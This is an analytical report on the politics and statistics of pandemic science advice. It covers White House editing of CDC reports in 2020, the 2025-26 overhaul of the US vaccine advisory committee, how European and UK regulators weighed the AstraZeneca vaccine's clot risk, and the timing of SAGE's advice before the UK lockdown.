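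## When politicians change the scientific advice

Boris Johnson rejected a "circuit breaker" lockdown in September 2020, but he left SAGE's paper unchanged, and the public could later read what he had rejected. In the United States that year, political appointees edited and delayed the CDC's work. Since 2025, the US government has also replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers.

A politician who openly overrules advice takes responsibility for the decision, and the advisers can keep giving their honest opinion. If he edits the advice instead, he publishes his own view under the scientists' name. Readers can't tell which sentences he changed, so once they learn about the editing they have reason to doubt the documents he left alone too. Replacing the advisers affects every later recommendation, and it shows the remaining scientists that they could lose their posts for disagreeing. Governments do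 have to appoint advisers, and a panel that nobody could replace would be unaccountable. But a politician who replaces all the members at once can pick people who will give the advice he wants.

### The CDC's public briefings

Most of the evidence about 2020 comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-majority panel of the House of Representatives, which published its main findings on the CDC in October 2022. Its staff reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents and spent over 100 hours interviewing 19 senior officials, including Robert Redfield, whom President Trump had appointed to run the CDC.

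On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters to expect the virus to spread in the United States and warned that it might severely disrupt everyday life. Share prices fell sharply, and the briefing angered Trump, as she later confirmed. That afternoon Alex Azar, the health secretary, told reporters that the disease was contained. The next day the CDC identified the first American infection with no link to travel.

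From 26 February, officials needed approval from Vice President Mike Pence's office to speak to major news outlets about the virus. The CDC had held 17 telephone briefings for journalists in January and February, but held no more until June. Redfield said that nobody told him briefings were forbidden, but that "for a while, none of our briefings were approved". The White House could therefore keep the scientists quiet through the worst of the first wave without giving an order that anyone could challenge.

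### The weekly report

The CDC publishes its scientists' findings in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR), which doctors and health departments read for early evidence about outbreaks. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, officials outside the CDC did not edit it or see drafts or summaries in advance.

In May 2020 the CDC's second-ranking official, Anne Schuchat, published an article in the MMWR about the government's early response. Two of Redfield's senior aides said that Azar was unhappy with it and had warned that the health department would take over approval of MMWR reports if the CDC did not "get in line". Redfield would not change the peer review process, but the CDC agreed to send summaries of forthcoming reports to political appointees. The recipients included Michael Caputo, a Trump ally who ran the department's public affairs, and his adviser Paul Alexander.

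The Select Subcommittee counted 19 scientific reports that officials tried to alter, delay or rebut. It concluded that the officials altered or delayed at least five. The table gives some of the clearest cases.

| Subject of the report | What changed |
|---|---|
| Early spread of the virus in the United States | The CDC changed the title to call the spread "limited" |
| An alert to doctors about a dangerous inflammatory syndrome in children | Caputo had it held for a day |
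| Prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine | Publication slipped from 30 June to 4 September |
| An outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia | Publication slipped by two days, and the CDC removed a reference to schools |

Some of these changes were small, and an honest editor might have made one or two of them. The hydroxychloroquine delay was more serious, because doctors had to wait two months for a warning that was ready in June. The CDC's scientists had found that prescriptions rose 80-fold in a year, although there was no good evidence that the drug worked against COVID-19 and some evidence that it could cause harm. Alexander asked colleagues whether the scientists' article was the one "we were shelving".

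The camp report came out about 15 minutes after Redfield finished testifying to Congress on 31 July. The MMWR's editor-in-chief, Charlotte Kent, said the report was delayed because of his testimony. Redfield did not remember the reason for the delay but doubted that it was related to his testimony.

On 8 August Alexander demanded that the CDC stop publishing the MMWR until he could read each report and "tweak" it. The CDC did not comply. Christine Casey, another editor, said her superior told her to delete Alexander's email and that she understood the order came from Redfield. She printed a copy first. Redfield denied giving the order and said he had only told staff to ignore Alexander. The superior did not recall telling Casey to delete anything.

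The editors resisted much of this pressure. Alexander wanted the report on early spread to include a passage praising the administration's "strong mitigation", but they left it out, and CDC officials told investigators that the MMWR had kept its scientific integrity. Redfield's role was less clear-cut, because he complained to Caputo about Alexander but had also sent Caputo a draft of the early-spread report and asked for comments.

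### Guidance for churches, workplaces and testing

The CDC's guidance to the public was easier to change, because other parts of government expected to comment on it. In 2020 the White House budget office in effect gained a veto over it. Redfield said the CDC usually could not issue guidance until that office approved.

Guidance for churches took the longest. The CDC sent a draft to the White House in April, and budget officials, lawyers and political advisers objected to it, particularly its advice on communion. When the CDC published advice for other settings on 14 May, it had to leave out the section on worship. Trump announced on 22 May that the guidance was coming and that churches should open "right now". The CDC then posted its own version, by mistake, according to Redfield. The following evening, the White House and Redfield told staff to replace it.

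Jay Butler, who was leading the CDC's COVID-19 response, made the switch with his team that night and then compared the two texts. The White House had removed references to face coverings, suggestions for online services, and advice to consider limiting choirs and queues. Lawyers have no special knowledge of whether singing spreads a virus, though a government may reasonably want them to check what a health agency says about a religious rite. Butler, a churchgoer who had discussed the advice with pastors, wrote that the new version was "not good public health". He later told investigators that he had wondered whether he should have agreed to the switch, and that the episode would haunt him.

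Officials also weakened advice for workplaces and prisons. The budget office thought that telling restaurants to keep people six feet apart was too prescriptive and would harm business. The CDC at first refused to remove the advice on social distancing, but then agreed to replace the specific distance with a link to a definition on another page. In April, officials worked with executives of Smithfield Foods to soften the CDC's recommendations for controlling a large outbreak at the company's pork plant in South Dakota. In June, a draft recommended routine testing in prisons and detention centres, including of people without symptoms. After a homeland security official complained to the White House, the published text did not mention these places.

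Sometimes the CDC published documents it had not written. Schuchat said that the agency "was handed" a statement on the importance of reopening schools, which it posted on its website in July 2020. Parents who read it there would have assumed that the agency's scientists had drafted it.

The change with the widest effect came on 24 August 2020, when the CDC stopped advising everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person to get a test. Its new guidance said that most contacts without symptoms did not necessarily need one. Infected people can pass on the virus before they feel ill, so many would not find out they were infected in time to protect others.

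Several officials said the change came from Scott Atlas, a radiologist who had joined the White House as an adviser in late July. Deborah Birx, the White House's coronavirus coordinator, wrote in an email of 11 August that Atlas thought identifying cases was "bad for the President's reelection". This is her summary of his views, and she strongly disagreed with him. Brett Giroir, who ran the government's testing effort, said the White House task force had approved a draft that still told all contacts to isolate for 14 days. He was surprised that the published version left this instruction out.

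Birx blamed the guidance for a steep fall in testing over the next three weeks. Some of the fall probably happened because infections had been declining since July and fewer people had a reason to seek a test. On 18 September the CDC reversed the change and again said that all close contacts needed a test. Redfield recalled that Atlas confronted him loudly and accused the CDC of acting without the task force's approval.

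### How strong the evidence is

The Select Subcommittee's best evidence is the officials' own emails, which leave little doubt about what Alexander wanted or who rewrote the church guidance. Its interpretation needs more caution, because Democratic staff wrote the report about a Republican administration and used words such as "brazen", and many of their witnesses were CDC scientists who had lost these arguments. The staff also did not get everything they asked for, and in December 2020 the subcommittee complained that the health department was still withholding important documents and witnesses.

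No one measured the harm either. Schuchat believed fewer Americans would have died early in the pandemic if the CDC had been free to speak. That is plausible, but the investigators could not estimate how many people would have listened.

In *Scientific Integrity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four health agencies, including the CDC and the NIH. It found that none had defined political interference or had a procedure for employees to report it. None could identify a formal internal complaint about it between 2010 and 2021.

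GAO then interviewed 16 employees at three of the agencies and set up a confidential hotline. Some employees said they had seen what they took to be interference but had not reported it because they feared retaliation, did not know whom to tell, or assumed their leaders already knew. A few at the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration thought officials had altered or suppressed scientific findings.

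GAO did not check these accounts, and 16 interviews are too few to establish how common interference was. But they show that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agency is free of interference. A CDC scientist who objected to the change in the church guidance would have had to complain to the leaders who ordered it.

### The case for political direction

Officials who want more control over a health agency have a serious argument. The CDC is part of the executive branch, and voters elect the president but not the agency's scientists. CDC statements can close businesses and move markets, as Messonnier's did. In an emergency, people also need to hear the same instructions from every part of government, so it makes sense for one office to coordinate them.

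This argument is strongest when the CDC uses legal powers. In the autumn of 2020, Redfield wanted to keep cruise ships in port until March 2021, but he said Pence decided against it. Pence could properly weigh cruise industry jobs against infections. Redfield then devised an order that let ships sail once they met safety conditions, and he was prepared to lose his job over it.

The argument is weaker when officials want scientists to supply the reasons for a policy. In March 2020 the administration used the CDC's public health powers to expel people seeking asylum at the land borders. Martin Cetron, whose division dealt with migration and quarantine, said outsiders had written the order and his team could not find evidence to justify it. He asked to be excused from the work, and Redfield signed the order. Trump was entitled to pursue a strict border policy, but he should have defended it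 as his own instead of presenting it as the CDC's judgement about a virus.

Republicans say that Democrats also let politics influence the CDC's advice. In February 2021, soon after Joe Biden took office, the CDC published guidance on reopening schools. Emails released later showed that the agency had discussed the draft with the American Federation of Teachers and adopted some of the union's wording, including a provision on remote work for teachers at high risk. A Republican-led House subcommittee took over the pandemic inquiry in 2023 and accused the union of helping to keep schools closed. The union and Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, replied that the agency routinely consulted people who would have to carry out its advice.

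GAO noted that in July 2021 several members of Congress also accused the CDC of revising its mask guidance for political reasons. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported that emails showed a second union, the National Education Association, influencing the guidance on masks in schools.

The CDC was right to consult teachers, who know things about classrooms that epidemiologists don't. But the union's members had a strong interest in the result, and parents who wanted schools open did not have the same access to the draft. This raises a similar concern to Smithfield's influence on advice for its own plant. The union had less power than the budget office, since it could not stop the CDC from publishing. The CDC could have answered much of the criticism by releasing the comments it received and listing the changes it made.

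### The vaccine advisers since 2025

The conflict since 2025 has been mostly about who gives the advice. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said that they had too many ties to drug companies and that replacing them all would restore public trust. Industry ties are a fair reason to exclude someone from a vote, but they do not explain why every member had to be dismissed, and the replacements still needed to know about vaccines.

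The administration then removed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, on 27 August 2025. The Senate had confirmed Monarez, a microbiologist, by 51 votes to 47 on 29 July. She was the first director to need its approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senate OKs new CDC director*. CIDRAP's *Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* attributes her dismissal to her refusal to fire CDC experts and to approve vaccine policy changes in advance. She told senators that Kennedy wanted her to sign off on changes to the childhood vaccine schedule without supporting data, PBS reported. Kennedy disputed her account. Administration officials said that she was not aligned with the president's agenda, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

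A president can reasonably expect an agency head to carry out his policies. But if Monarez's account is right, Kennedy wanted her to accept the committee's recommendations before the committee had made them, so its meetings would have had no effect on her decision.

Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, became acting director, followed by Jay Bhattacharya. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children. Techdirt, a strongly critical blog, said that the new schedule imitated Denmark's and did not appear to have come from ACIP, even though Kennedy had appointed members to it.

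The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the January cuts (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). He also set aside votes by the new committee, including those to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccine. He found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people and broken a law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced, and he barred 13 of the appointees from serving.

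The government appealed only against the ban on the 13 members. Its lawyer told the appeals court on 6 October that the committee could not meet, because the judge might block any new members too. The medical groups' lawyer said the ban was protecting public health. Some appeal judges were doubtful, and Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointments. *Murphy's Law* (Turley, 2026), a legal commentator's attack on the ruling, stressed that the Supreme Court had already rebuked Murphy twice in immigration cases. Those rebukes are weak evidence about whether he was right on vaccines, and Barron's objection is a better reason for doubt.

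ACIP did not meet between the March ruling and the October hearing, and cancelled two meetings. The government and the medical groups blame each other. The government says it needs a working committee to issue recommendations on flu and other vaccines. The medical groups said the health department had itself stalled the appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reported that a judge in California let a group of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts in September.

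Trump meanwhile took a more direct approach. On 10 August he signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. This may be bad medical advice, but parents could at least see that it came from the president and ask their doctor whether to follow it.

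Other groups have begun to do ACIP's work. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own childhood schedule, and alliances of states in the West and the Northeast have issued joint vaccine advice. The University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP, runs the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews the evidence. Doctors can turn to these groups while the official committee cannot meet, but the groups can't fully replace it, because federal law ties insurance coverage and free vaccines for poorer children to ACIP's recommendations. Parents may also hear different advice in different states, the confusion that opponents of rival expert groups predicted.

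### How the safeguards held up

In 2020 the MMWR's independence depended mainly on custom. Political appointees had stayed away from it for decades, but one threat from Azar was enough to get them onto the mailing list. Publicity protected the MMWR better than custom had. A reporter from *Politico* asked the health department about Alexander on 9 September 2020. Two days later the CDC removed him from the list, and within a week he had left the department. Redfield said he had already complained to Caputo about Alexander several times.

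After GAO's audit, the agencies wrote the missing rules. The CDC's October 2024 policy prohibits political interference, which it defines as shaping science "for political advantage" or in ways that undermine professional judgement. Staff can take concerns to a scientific integrity officer. The health department added an optional training course in January 2025, but GAO found that only 131 CDC employees had taken it by that March. The new rules might help a scientist whose report someone has altered, but they did not stop Kennedy from dismissing the committee or the administration from removing Monarez. An integrity officer is also poorly placed to discipline the secretary who runs the department.

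Senate confirmation was supposed to give the CDC director more standing. Monarez lasted less than a month, and the agency then went almost a year without a confirmed director. In early August 2026, the Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general. WABE's *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* reported that public health experts had been cautiously optimistic about her nomination, partly because Trump, rather than Kennedy, had chosen her. WABE also reported that political appointees with little or no health training had been staffing the director's office.

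The courts have done the most to reverse particular decisions, but they took nine months to act on the dismissals of June 2025. Judge Murphy's order blocked unqualified members but did not reinstate the dismissed members, so the country has had no working committee since.

Redfield told investigators that the CDC needed "greater independence" in public health decisions. Congress could try to provide it by giving the director a fixed term and limiting the grounds for dismissal. That would make it harder for voters to correct an agency that was wrong. It also might not survive in court, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several commissions that were meant to be independent while their cases continued. A more modest rule would require the CDC to publish its scientists' draft alongside any version that political officials had changed. Under that rule, the White House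 could still have issued its own advice to churches, but pastors would have been able to read Butler's version too.

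## How regulators judged the AstraZeneca vaccine's clot risk in weeks

In March 2021, medicines regulators in Europe had to judge whether the COVID-19 vaccine developed by the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca was causing rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. The vaccine was cheap and easy to store, and governments there were urging people to take it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its UK counterpart, the MHRA, reached their main conclusions on 7 April, less than four weeks after Denmark stopped using the vaccine. They also published many of the numbers behind those conclusions, so the episode is a good test of whether fast advice can be both open and sound.

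### An unusual combination of symptoms

Blood clots are common, so some people will have one soon after a vaccination by coincidence. By 10 March, doctors had reported 30 cases among about 5 million recipients in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022). The EMA, which counted clots of every kind, said this was no more than in the general population.

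A few patients had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain blood from the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the blood components that help form clots. This combination was strange because doctors would normally expect a shortage of platelets to cause bleeding. Several groups reported it in late February, and researchers now think it is probably an immune reaction against a protein called platelet factor 4, according to *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2*. Such cases were easy to miss among hundreds of ordinary clots unless someone counted them separately.

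Regulators then compared the number of reported cases with the number expected by chance. They calculated the expected number by multiplying the number of people vaccinated by the condition's normal rate and by the length of time after the dose. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) gives the results up to 16 March for people under 50 in the 14 days after vaccination. Doctors had reported 12 cases of clots in the brain's veins, when the agency expected 1.35, and five cases of clotting in many vessels at once, when it expected less than one. The agency saw no similar excess in older people.

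If the background figure was right, the probability of 12 or more brain clots occurring by chance was less than one in ten million. If the true background rate was three times as high, the probability was still only about one in 1,000.

The background figure was the least reliable part of the comparison. It came from before the pandemic, so it left out clots caused by COVID-19 itself. The Commission on Human Medicines (2021), which advises UK ministers on medicines, noted on 31 March that nobody knew exactly how often brain clots with low platelets occur in unvaccinated people. Doctors who had read about the clots were also more likely to report a case. These problems made the size of the excess uncertain, but they could hardly explain a ninefold difference.

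The result for ordinary clots was less reassuring than it seemed. A doctor who treats a clot in someone's leg may not think to report it as a vaccine reaction, so a low number of reports does not prove that clots were rare.

### From the first pauses to the age limits

In the UK, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises on who should be offered each vaccine, separately from the MHRA. The main steps were:

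- 11 March: Denmark pauses the vaccine after reports of clots, including one death. The EMA sees no indication that the vaccine is responsible, according to EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*.
- 16 March: By now 17 of the EU's 27 members have suspended the vaccine, as *Information and vaccine hesitancy* records. Germany explains its own suspension by citing seven cases of severe brain clots among 1.6 million recipients.
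- 18 March: The EMA has reviewed 18 cases of brain clots and seven of clotting in many vessels, with nine deaths, among about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area. It calls a causal link possible but unproven and says the benefits still outweigh the risks. Most countries resume within about a week.
- 31 March: Germany limits the vaccine to people over 60 and some priority groups.
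- 7 April: The EMA lists the clots as a very rare side effect, after reviewing 62 cases in the brain and 24 in the abdomen among roughly 25 million recipients. The MHRA reports 79 UK cases and 19 deaths after 20.2 million doses, or about four cases per million. Neither agency recommends an age limit, but JCVI (2021) advises that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine.
- 14 April: Denmark stops using the vaccine altogether.
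- 7 May: The JCVI extends its advice to healthy adults under 40. The UK count had reached 242 cases by 28 April, or 10.5 per million doses, according to SPS's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40*.

The details of Germany's and Denmark's decisions come from Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*.

The EMA was more candid than the MHRA on 18 March. The British agency had five reports of brain clots with low platelets among 11 million people, fewer than one per million, and stressed that nobody had established a causal link. Munir Pirmohamed, who chaired the Commission on Human Medicines, said the evidence did not suggest that the vaccine caused blood clots. But the notes to the MHRA's *UK regulator confirms that people should continue to receive the COVID-19 vaccine* put Germany's rate at four per million doses,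 nearly nine times the British one. The UK had vaccinated its oldest people first, so it had less evidence about the young adults who seemed most at risk.

By 31 March the UK had 44 reports of brain clots with low platelets, although the number of doses had not quite doubled. Some of these were probably older cases that doctors recognised only after the publicity. The MHRA was right to say that its own data did not establish a link, but the German figure should have made it more cautious.

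The EMA made a similar mistake about age. On 31 March, according to its *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, it said its review had not identified any specific risk factor, including age. Two weeks earlier, it had found more cases than expected only in people under 50. It had some reason to hesitate, because several countries had given the vaccine mainly to younger people, many of them women. But comparing cases with the number expected in each age group already allows for much of this imbalance.

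### One row of the Winton Centre's chart

Once regulators accepted that the vaccine might cause clots, they had to weigh that risk against the illness the vaccine prevented. The MHRA asked the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge to help explain how the two compared. The centre's staff did the work in about 24 hours, the NZ Herald reported.

They estimated how many clots the vaccine would cause among 100,000 people of each age, and how many admissions to intensive care it would prevent over 16 weeks. The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) explains that they chose intensive care because people would probably feel it was about as serious as the clots. The table shows the estimates for people aged 20 to 29, from the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

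| Exposure to the virus | New infections per 10,000 people a day | When the UK was near this level | Intensive care admissions prevented | Clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | March 2021 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 6 | February 2021 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| High | 20 | Peak of the second wave | 6.9 | 1.1 |

At low exposure, about 20 of the 100,000 would catch the virus each day, or 2,240 over 16 weeks. Roughly one of those infected would need intensive care. The Winton Centre assumed that the vaccine prevented 80% of these admissions, which gives the figure of 0.8 admissions prevented. The clot figure came from the MHRA's case reports, smoothed across age groups because there were so few cases.

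The vaccine's benefit rises with the infection rate, but the clot risk comes once, with the first dose, and doesn't depend on that rate. For people in their twenties, the benefit and risk are equal at about three infections per 10,000 people a day. UK infections fell below that rate between February and March 2021, so on this measure the benefit to this age group no longer outweighed the risk by March. For people in their sixties, the benefit still outweighed the risk. Even at low exposure, the vaccine prevented 14.1 admissions for every 0.2 clots it caused.

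The decimal places in the figures for young people overstate their precision. JCVI acknowledged a "high level of uncertainty" about the clot rate by age. If the true clot rate among people in their twenties was double the April estimate, the vaccine's benefit and harm would also have been equal at February's infection rate.

The chart also did not count ordinary hospital stays, long COVID, protection for other people, or anything after 16 weeks, all of which favour the vaccine. But it compared the vaccine with no vaccine, when many young British people could soon have the Pfizer or Moderna one instead. The Winton Centre pointed out both limitations in the text accompanying the chart.

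By 30 April infections had fallen to 0.6 per 10,000 people a day, and the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) added a fourth infection level. Scaling the April chart down to that level gives about 0.2 admissions prevented among people in their twenties, against 1.1 clots. For people in their thirties, both figures are about 0.8. A week later the JCVI raised its age limit to cover them.

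### Why regulators reached different policies

Much of the disagreement came from the bodies' different jobs. The EMA had to judge one product for countries with very different epidemics, so it asked whether the vaccine did more good than harm overall. After a meeting of health ministers, the EU's health commissioner asked the agency for more detail, according to EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*. The agency responded on 23 April with charts based on the Winton Centre's. EMA's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) compared clots with hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths at monthly rates of 55, 401 and 886 infections per 100,000 people, so each government could decide based on its own situation. The EMA initially mislabelled the rates as daily and later issued a correction.

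The JCVI was planning a single country's vaccination programme. Its May advice, in *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021), depended on infections staying low, other vaccines being available, and the programme remaining fast and popular. If any of these conditions worsened, the JCVI said, people in their thirties were better off with any authorised vaccine than with none. The MHRA kept its own position, but this did not contradict the JCVI's advice, because the MHRA agreed that the benefits and risks were "more finely balanced for younger people".

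Denmark's conditions were even more favourable. Its officials said the epidemic was under control, most of the people at greatest risk had already been vaccinated and other vaccines were available. Germany, by contrast, dropped its age limits in early May to speed up vaccination.

Judgments of the vaccine also depended on assumptions about the future. MHRA slides released by the UK government describe one benefit-risk assessment that used COVID-19 deaths in the EU over 12 months. The MHRA instead used the lower number of deaths it expected in a British third wave. Assuming more COVID-19 deaths makes the vaccine's benefits look larger relative to its risks, even if the estimated number of clots is the same.

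### How close the early estimates were

Regulators were right that the clots were real and rare, but their early estimates of the rate were too low. The UK figure rose from under one per million on 18 March to about four on 7 April and 10.5 by the end of April. In May an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put the rate at 10 to 20 per million. Part of the rise came from a change in what the MHRA counted, because the 18 March figure included only brain clots, while the later ones also included clots in other veins.

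Later researchers used health records, which do not depend on a doctor deciding to report a case. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2* included a cohort of 5.6 million vaccinated people in the UK. The researchers expected four cases of brain clots after a first AstraZeneca dose and found 12 more than that, an excess of about three per million people. On 7 April the MHRA's reports had implied about two per million for brain clots with low platelets. That is close for an estimate made within weeks, though 12 extra cases is a small number to check it against.

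The EMA's claim that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots also held up fairly well. In *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia*, the rate of common vein clots after a first AstraZeneca dose was 0.92 times the expected rate. People who caught COVID-19 had 630 such clots, compared with an expected 61.

A Scottish study, *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events*, also found no overall link. In one of its comparisons, however, people aged 16 to 39 had about ten more vein clots per 100,000 doses than expected. Many young people vaccinated early had health conditions that put them in a priority group, which may explain some of this excess.

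### What the public could check

Outsiders could repeat the most important calculations. The EMA published both the expected and reported numbers of cases, and the MHRA broke down its cases and deaths by sex and gave some detail on age. The Winton Centre listed its data sources and assumptions.

A sceptical statistician could test the benefit side of the chart but not the harm side, which was more uncertain. Commission on Human Medicines documents from April 2021 show that the expert group that reviewed the British cases marked its minutes "NOT FOR PUBLICATION", and the government released them only later. By 6 May the MHRA had still not published its clot counts in the five-year age bands that the Winton Centre had used.

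The MHRA also repeatedly described the clots as "extremely rare and unlikely to occur", which gave readers no more information than "four in a million". It could have given a range around that figure and warned that late reports might raise the estimate. The experiments on public trust suggest that a range would have done little to reduce trust in the agency.

In her April 2026 *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett concluded that safety concerns about the vaccines were identified quickly, but that regulators needed better patient data. She also reported that people injured by vaccines felt silenced. Regulators had repeated how rare the injuries were so often that those who suffered one could easily feel nobody wanted to hear about it.

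### Confidence and uptake

Many people worried that the pauses would put the public off vaccines. In a YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven European countries from 12 to 18 March, more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* estimated that hesitancy rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspension, and that most of the effect was short-lived.

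To test whether pausing the vaccine discouraged people from getting vaccinated, Jain and Lorgelly compared how uptake changed between January and early May 2021 in 19 countries that paused it and nine that did not. They estimated that the pauses reduced uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine by 0.52% and of both doses by 1.49%, but neither result was statistically significant.

This is reasonable evidence against a collapse in confidence, but with only 28 countries the study could have missed a modest effect. People in countries that kept using the vaccine could also read about the pauses in neighbouring countries, so the study would understate the damage. It also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so it doesn't show the effect of a permanent withdrawal.

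The effects may have been worse where governments had few alternatives. The vaccine was central to COVAX, the international scheme supplying poorer countries, and some African countries delayed their rollouts because of the news from Europe, according to Axios' *EU regulator finds "possible" link between AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots* (2021). The JCVI had made its advice on age limits conditional on having another vaccine, so the British limits made little sense for a country that could not get one, but headlines about the limits spread more easily than this condition did.

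Australia had planned to make 50 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine itself. In April 2021 it stopped using the vaccine for most people under 50 and bought 20 million more Pfizer doses, Pugh and colleagues report. It had very few infections at the time, so the Winton Centre's method would have favoured waiting for Pfizer. But many Australians were still unvaccinated when the Delta variant began to spread in Sydney that June. A calculation based on current infections can badly underestimate the benefit of vaccinating immediately if an outbreak begins before the alternative vaccine arrives.

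### Were the pauses prudent or costly?

Supporters of the pauses can point out that Germany's seven cases were well above the number expected, and that officials could not know how many more would follow, because the clots took up to two weeks to appear and longer to be recognised. Pausing spared people an unknown risk while experts investigated. It might also have helped confidence in the long run by showing that regulators took safety seriously. Jain and Lorgelly concluded that fear of damaging confidence should not by itself stop regulators from following their usual safety procedures.

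Critics reply that delaying vaccination also kills people. The Tony Blair Institute, which was campaigning for faster vaccination, argued that the restrictions discouraged people from taking a vaccine that worked. Pugh and colleagues describe the harm from delay in terms of how many people have to wait, how likely they are to die if infected, and how much virus is circulating.

Their figures allow a rough calculation. If a million people aged 70 to 74 waited an extra week for the vaccine at the UK's March infection level, about 1,400 would catch the virus, and at a fatality rate of 1.7%, about 24 would die. A vaccine that prevented 80% of those deaths would save 19 people. If it caused 10.5 clots per million and a quarter of them were fatal, it would kill two or three. For people aged 55 to 59, whose fatality rate was about 0.3%, vaccinating a week earlier would save three or four people,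 and the vaccine would go on protecting the group in later weeks.

A short pause therefore did little harm to young adults but much more to older people who were still waiting. A pause also saves lives only if officials use the time to change their policy, since otherwise the same people face the same clot risk when vaccination resumes. Germany changed its policy by limiting the vaccine to older people. Governments would have done better to pause it only for younger adults, from 18 March at the latest, when the EMA published figures showing excess clots in people under 50 but not in older people.

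## Who was responsible for the delays of early 2020?

In early 2020, two months passed between SAGE's first meeting on the coronavirus and the British government's order to stay at home. Official inquiries agree that the UK acted too late, but they disagree about why. MPs who reported in 2021 thought scientists and ministers had shared a mistaken policy. Heather Hallett, who reported in 2025, put most of the blame on the UK's governments.

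A better advisory system would not have helped much if scientists gave clear warnings in time and ministers were slow to act on them. But if the advice itself came late, SAGE's methods may have led to deaths.

### January to 23 March 2020

Evans compared the minutes of SAGE's first 18 meetings on the virus with what ministers announced at the time. On 28 January SAGE estimated that each infected person in China was infecting two or three others and that cases were doubling every three to four days. It also adopted the government's worst case for pandemic flu, which allowed for up to 750,000 extra deaths in the UK. A few days later its modellers warned that accurate estimates for the UK would come weeks after the virus had spread widely there. At that rate of doubling, waiting three weeks would mean about 64 times as many infections.

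On 25 February SAGE discussed ways to slow the virus, such as closing schools, isolating sick people and their households, and reducing social contact. Members had little confidence in the modelling but thought more work was unlikely to change the results soon. Two days later they considered a worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died, which Evans works out as 480,000 deaths. They advised that all the measures together might bring R down to about 1. They said it was a political decision whether to begin with strict measures or add them gradually.

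Ministers had therefore been warned and had a choice before the end of February. Yet Boris Johnson did not chair the COBR crisis committee until 2 March, as The Doctor, a magazine for British doctors, noted. Hallett called February "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*.

The table follows the next three weeks, using Evans's account.

| Date | Confirmed UK cases | SAGE and its modellers | Ministers |
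|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 51 | Think it highly likely that the virus is already spreading steadily in the UK | Publish an action plan and tell most people to go about business as usual |
| 5 March | 114 | See no scientific grounds yet for moving on from containment, but support home isolation within one to two weeks | Make no immediate change. On 9 March Johnson says containment is very unlikely to work on its own |
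| 10 March | 373 | Estimate 5,000 to 10,000 actual cases and put the UK four to five weeks behind Italy | On 12 March, ask people with symptoms to stay at home |
| 13 March | 797 | Realise that the epidemic is further ahead than they thought, because data have been arriving five to seven days late | Announce nothing new until 16 March |
| 16 March | 1,543 | Call for more social distancing as soon as possible | Ask everyone to avoid pubs, travel and non-essential contact |
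| 18 March | 2,626 | Support closing schools nationally | Announce school closures the same day, and close pubs and restaurants on 20 March |
| 23 March | 6,650 | Advise that people still need to reduce their contacts | Order people to stay at home |

SAGE did not press ministers for a lockdown until the middle of March. A paper for its 10 March meeting recommended against starting with the strictest measures, because infections could surge once the government lifted them. The New Statesman (2020) quoted SAGE's advice that a second peak was a "near certainty" in countries such as China that were suppressing the virus heavily. The UK had a second wave, but China kept its outbreaks small for more than two years. SAGE also seems to have given too little weight to what a country could do with the time gained by suppressing the virus, such as expanding testing and learning how to treat patients.

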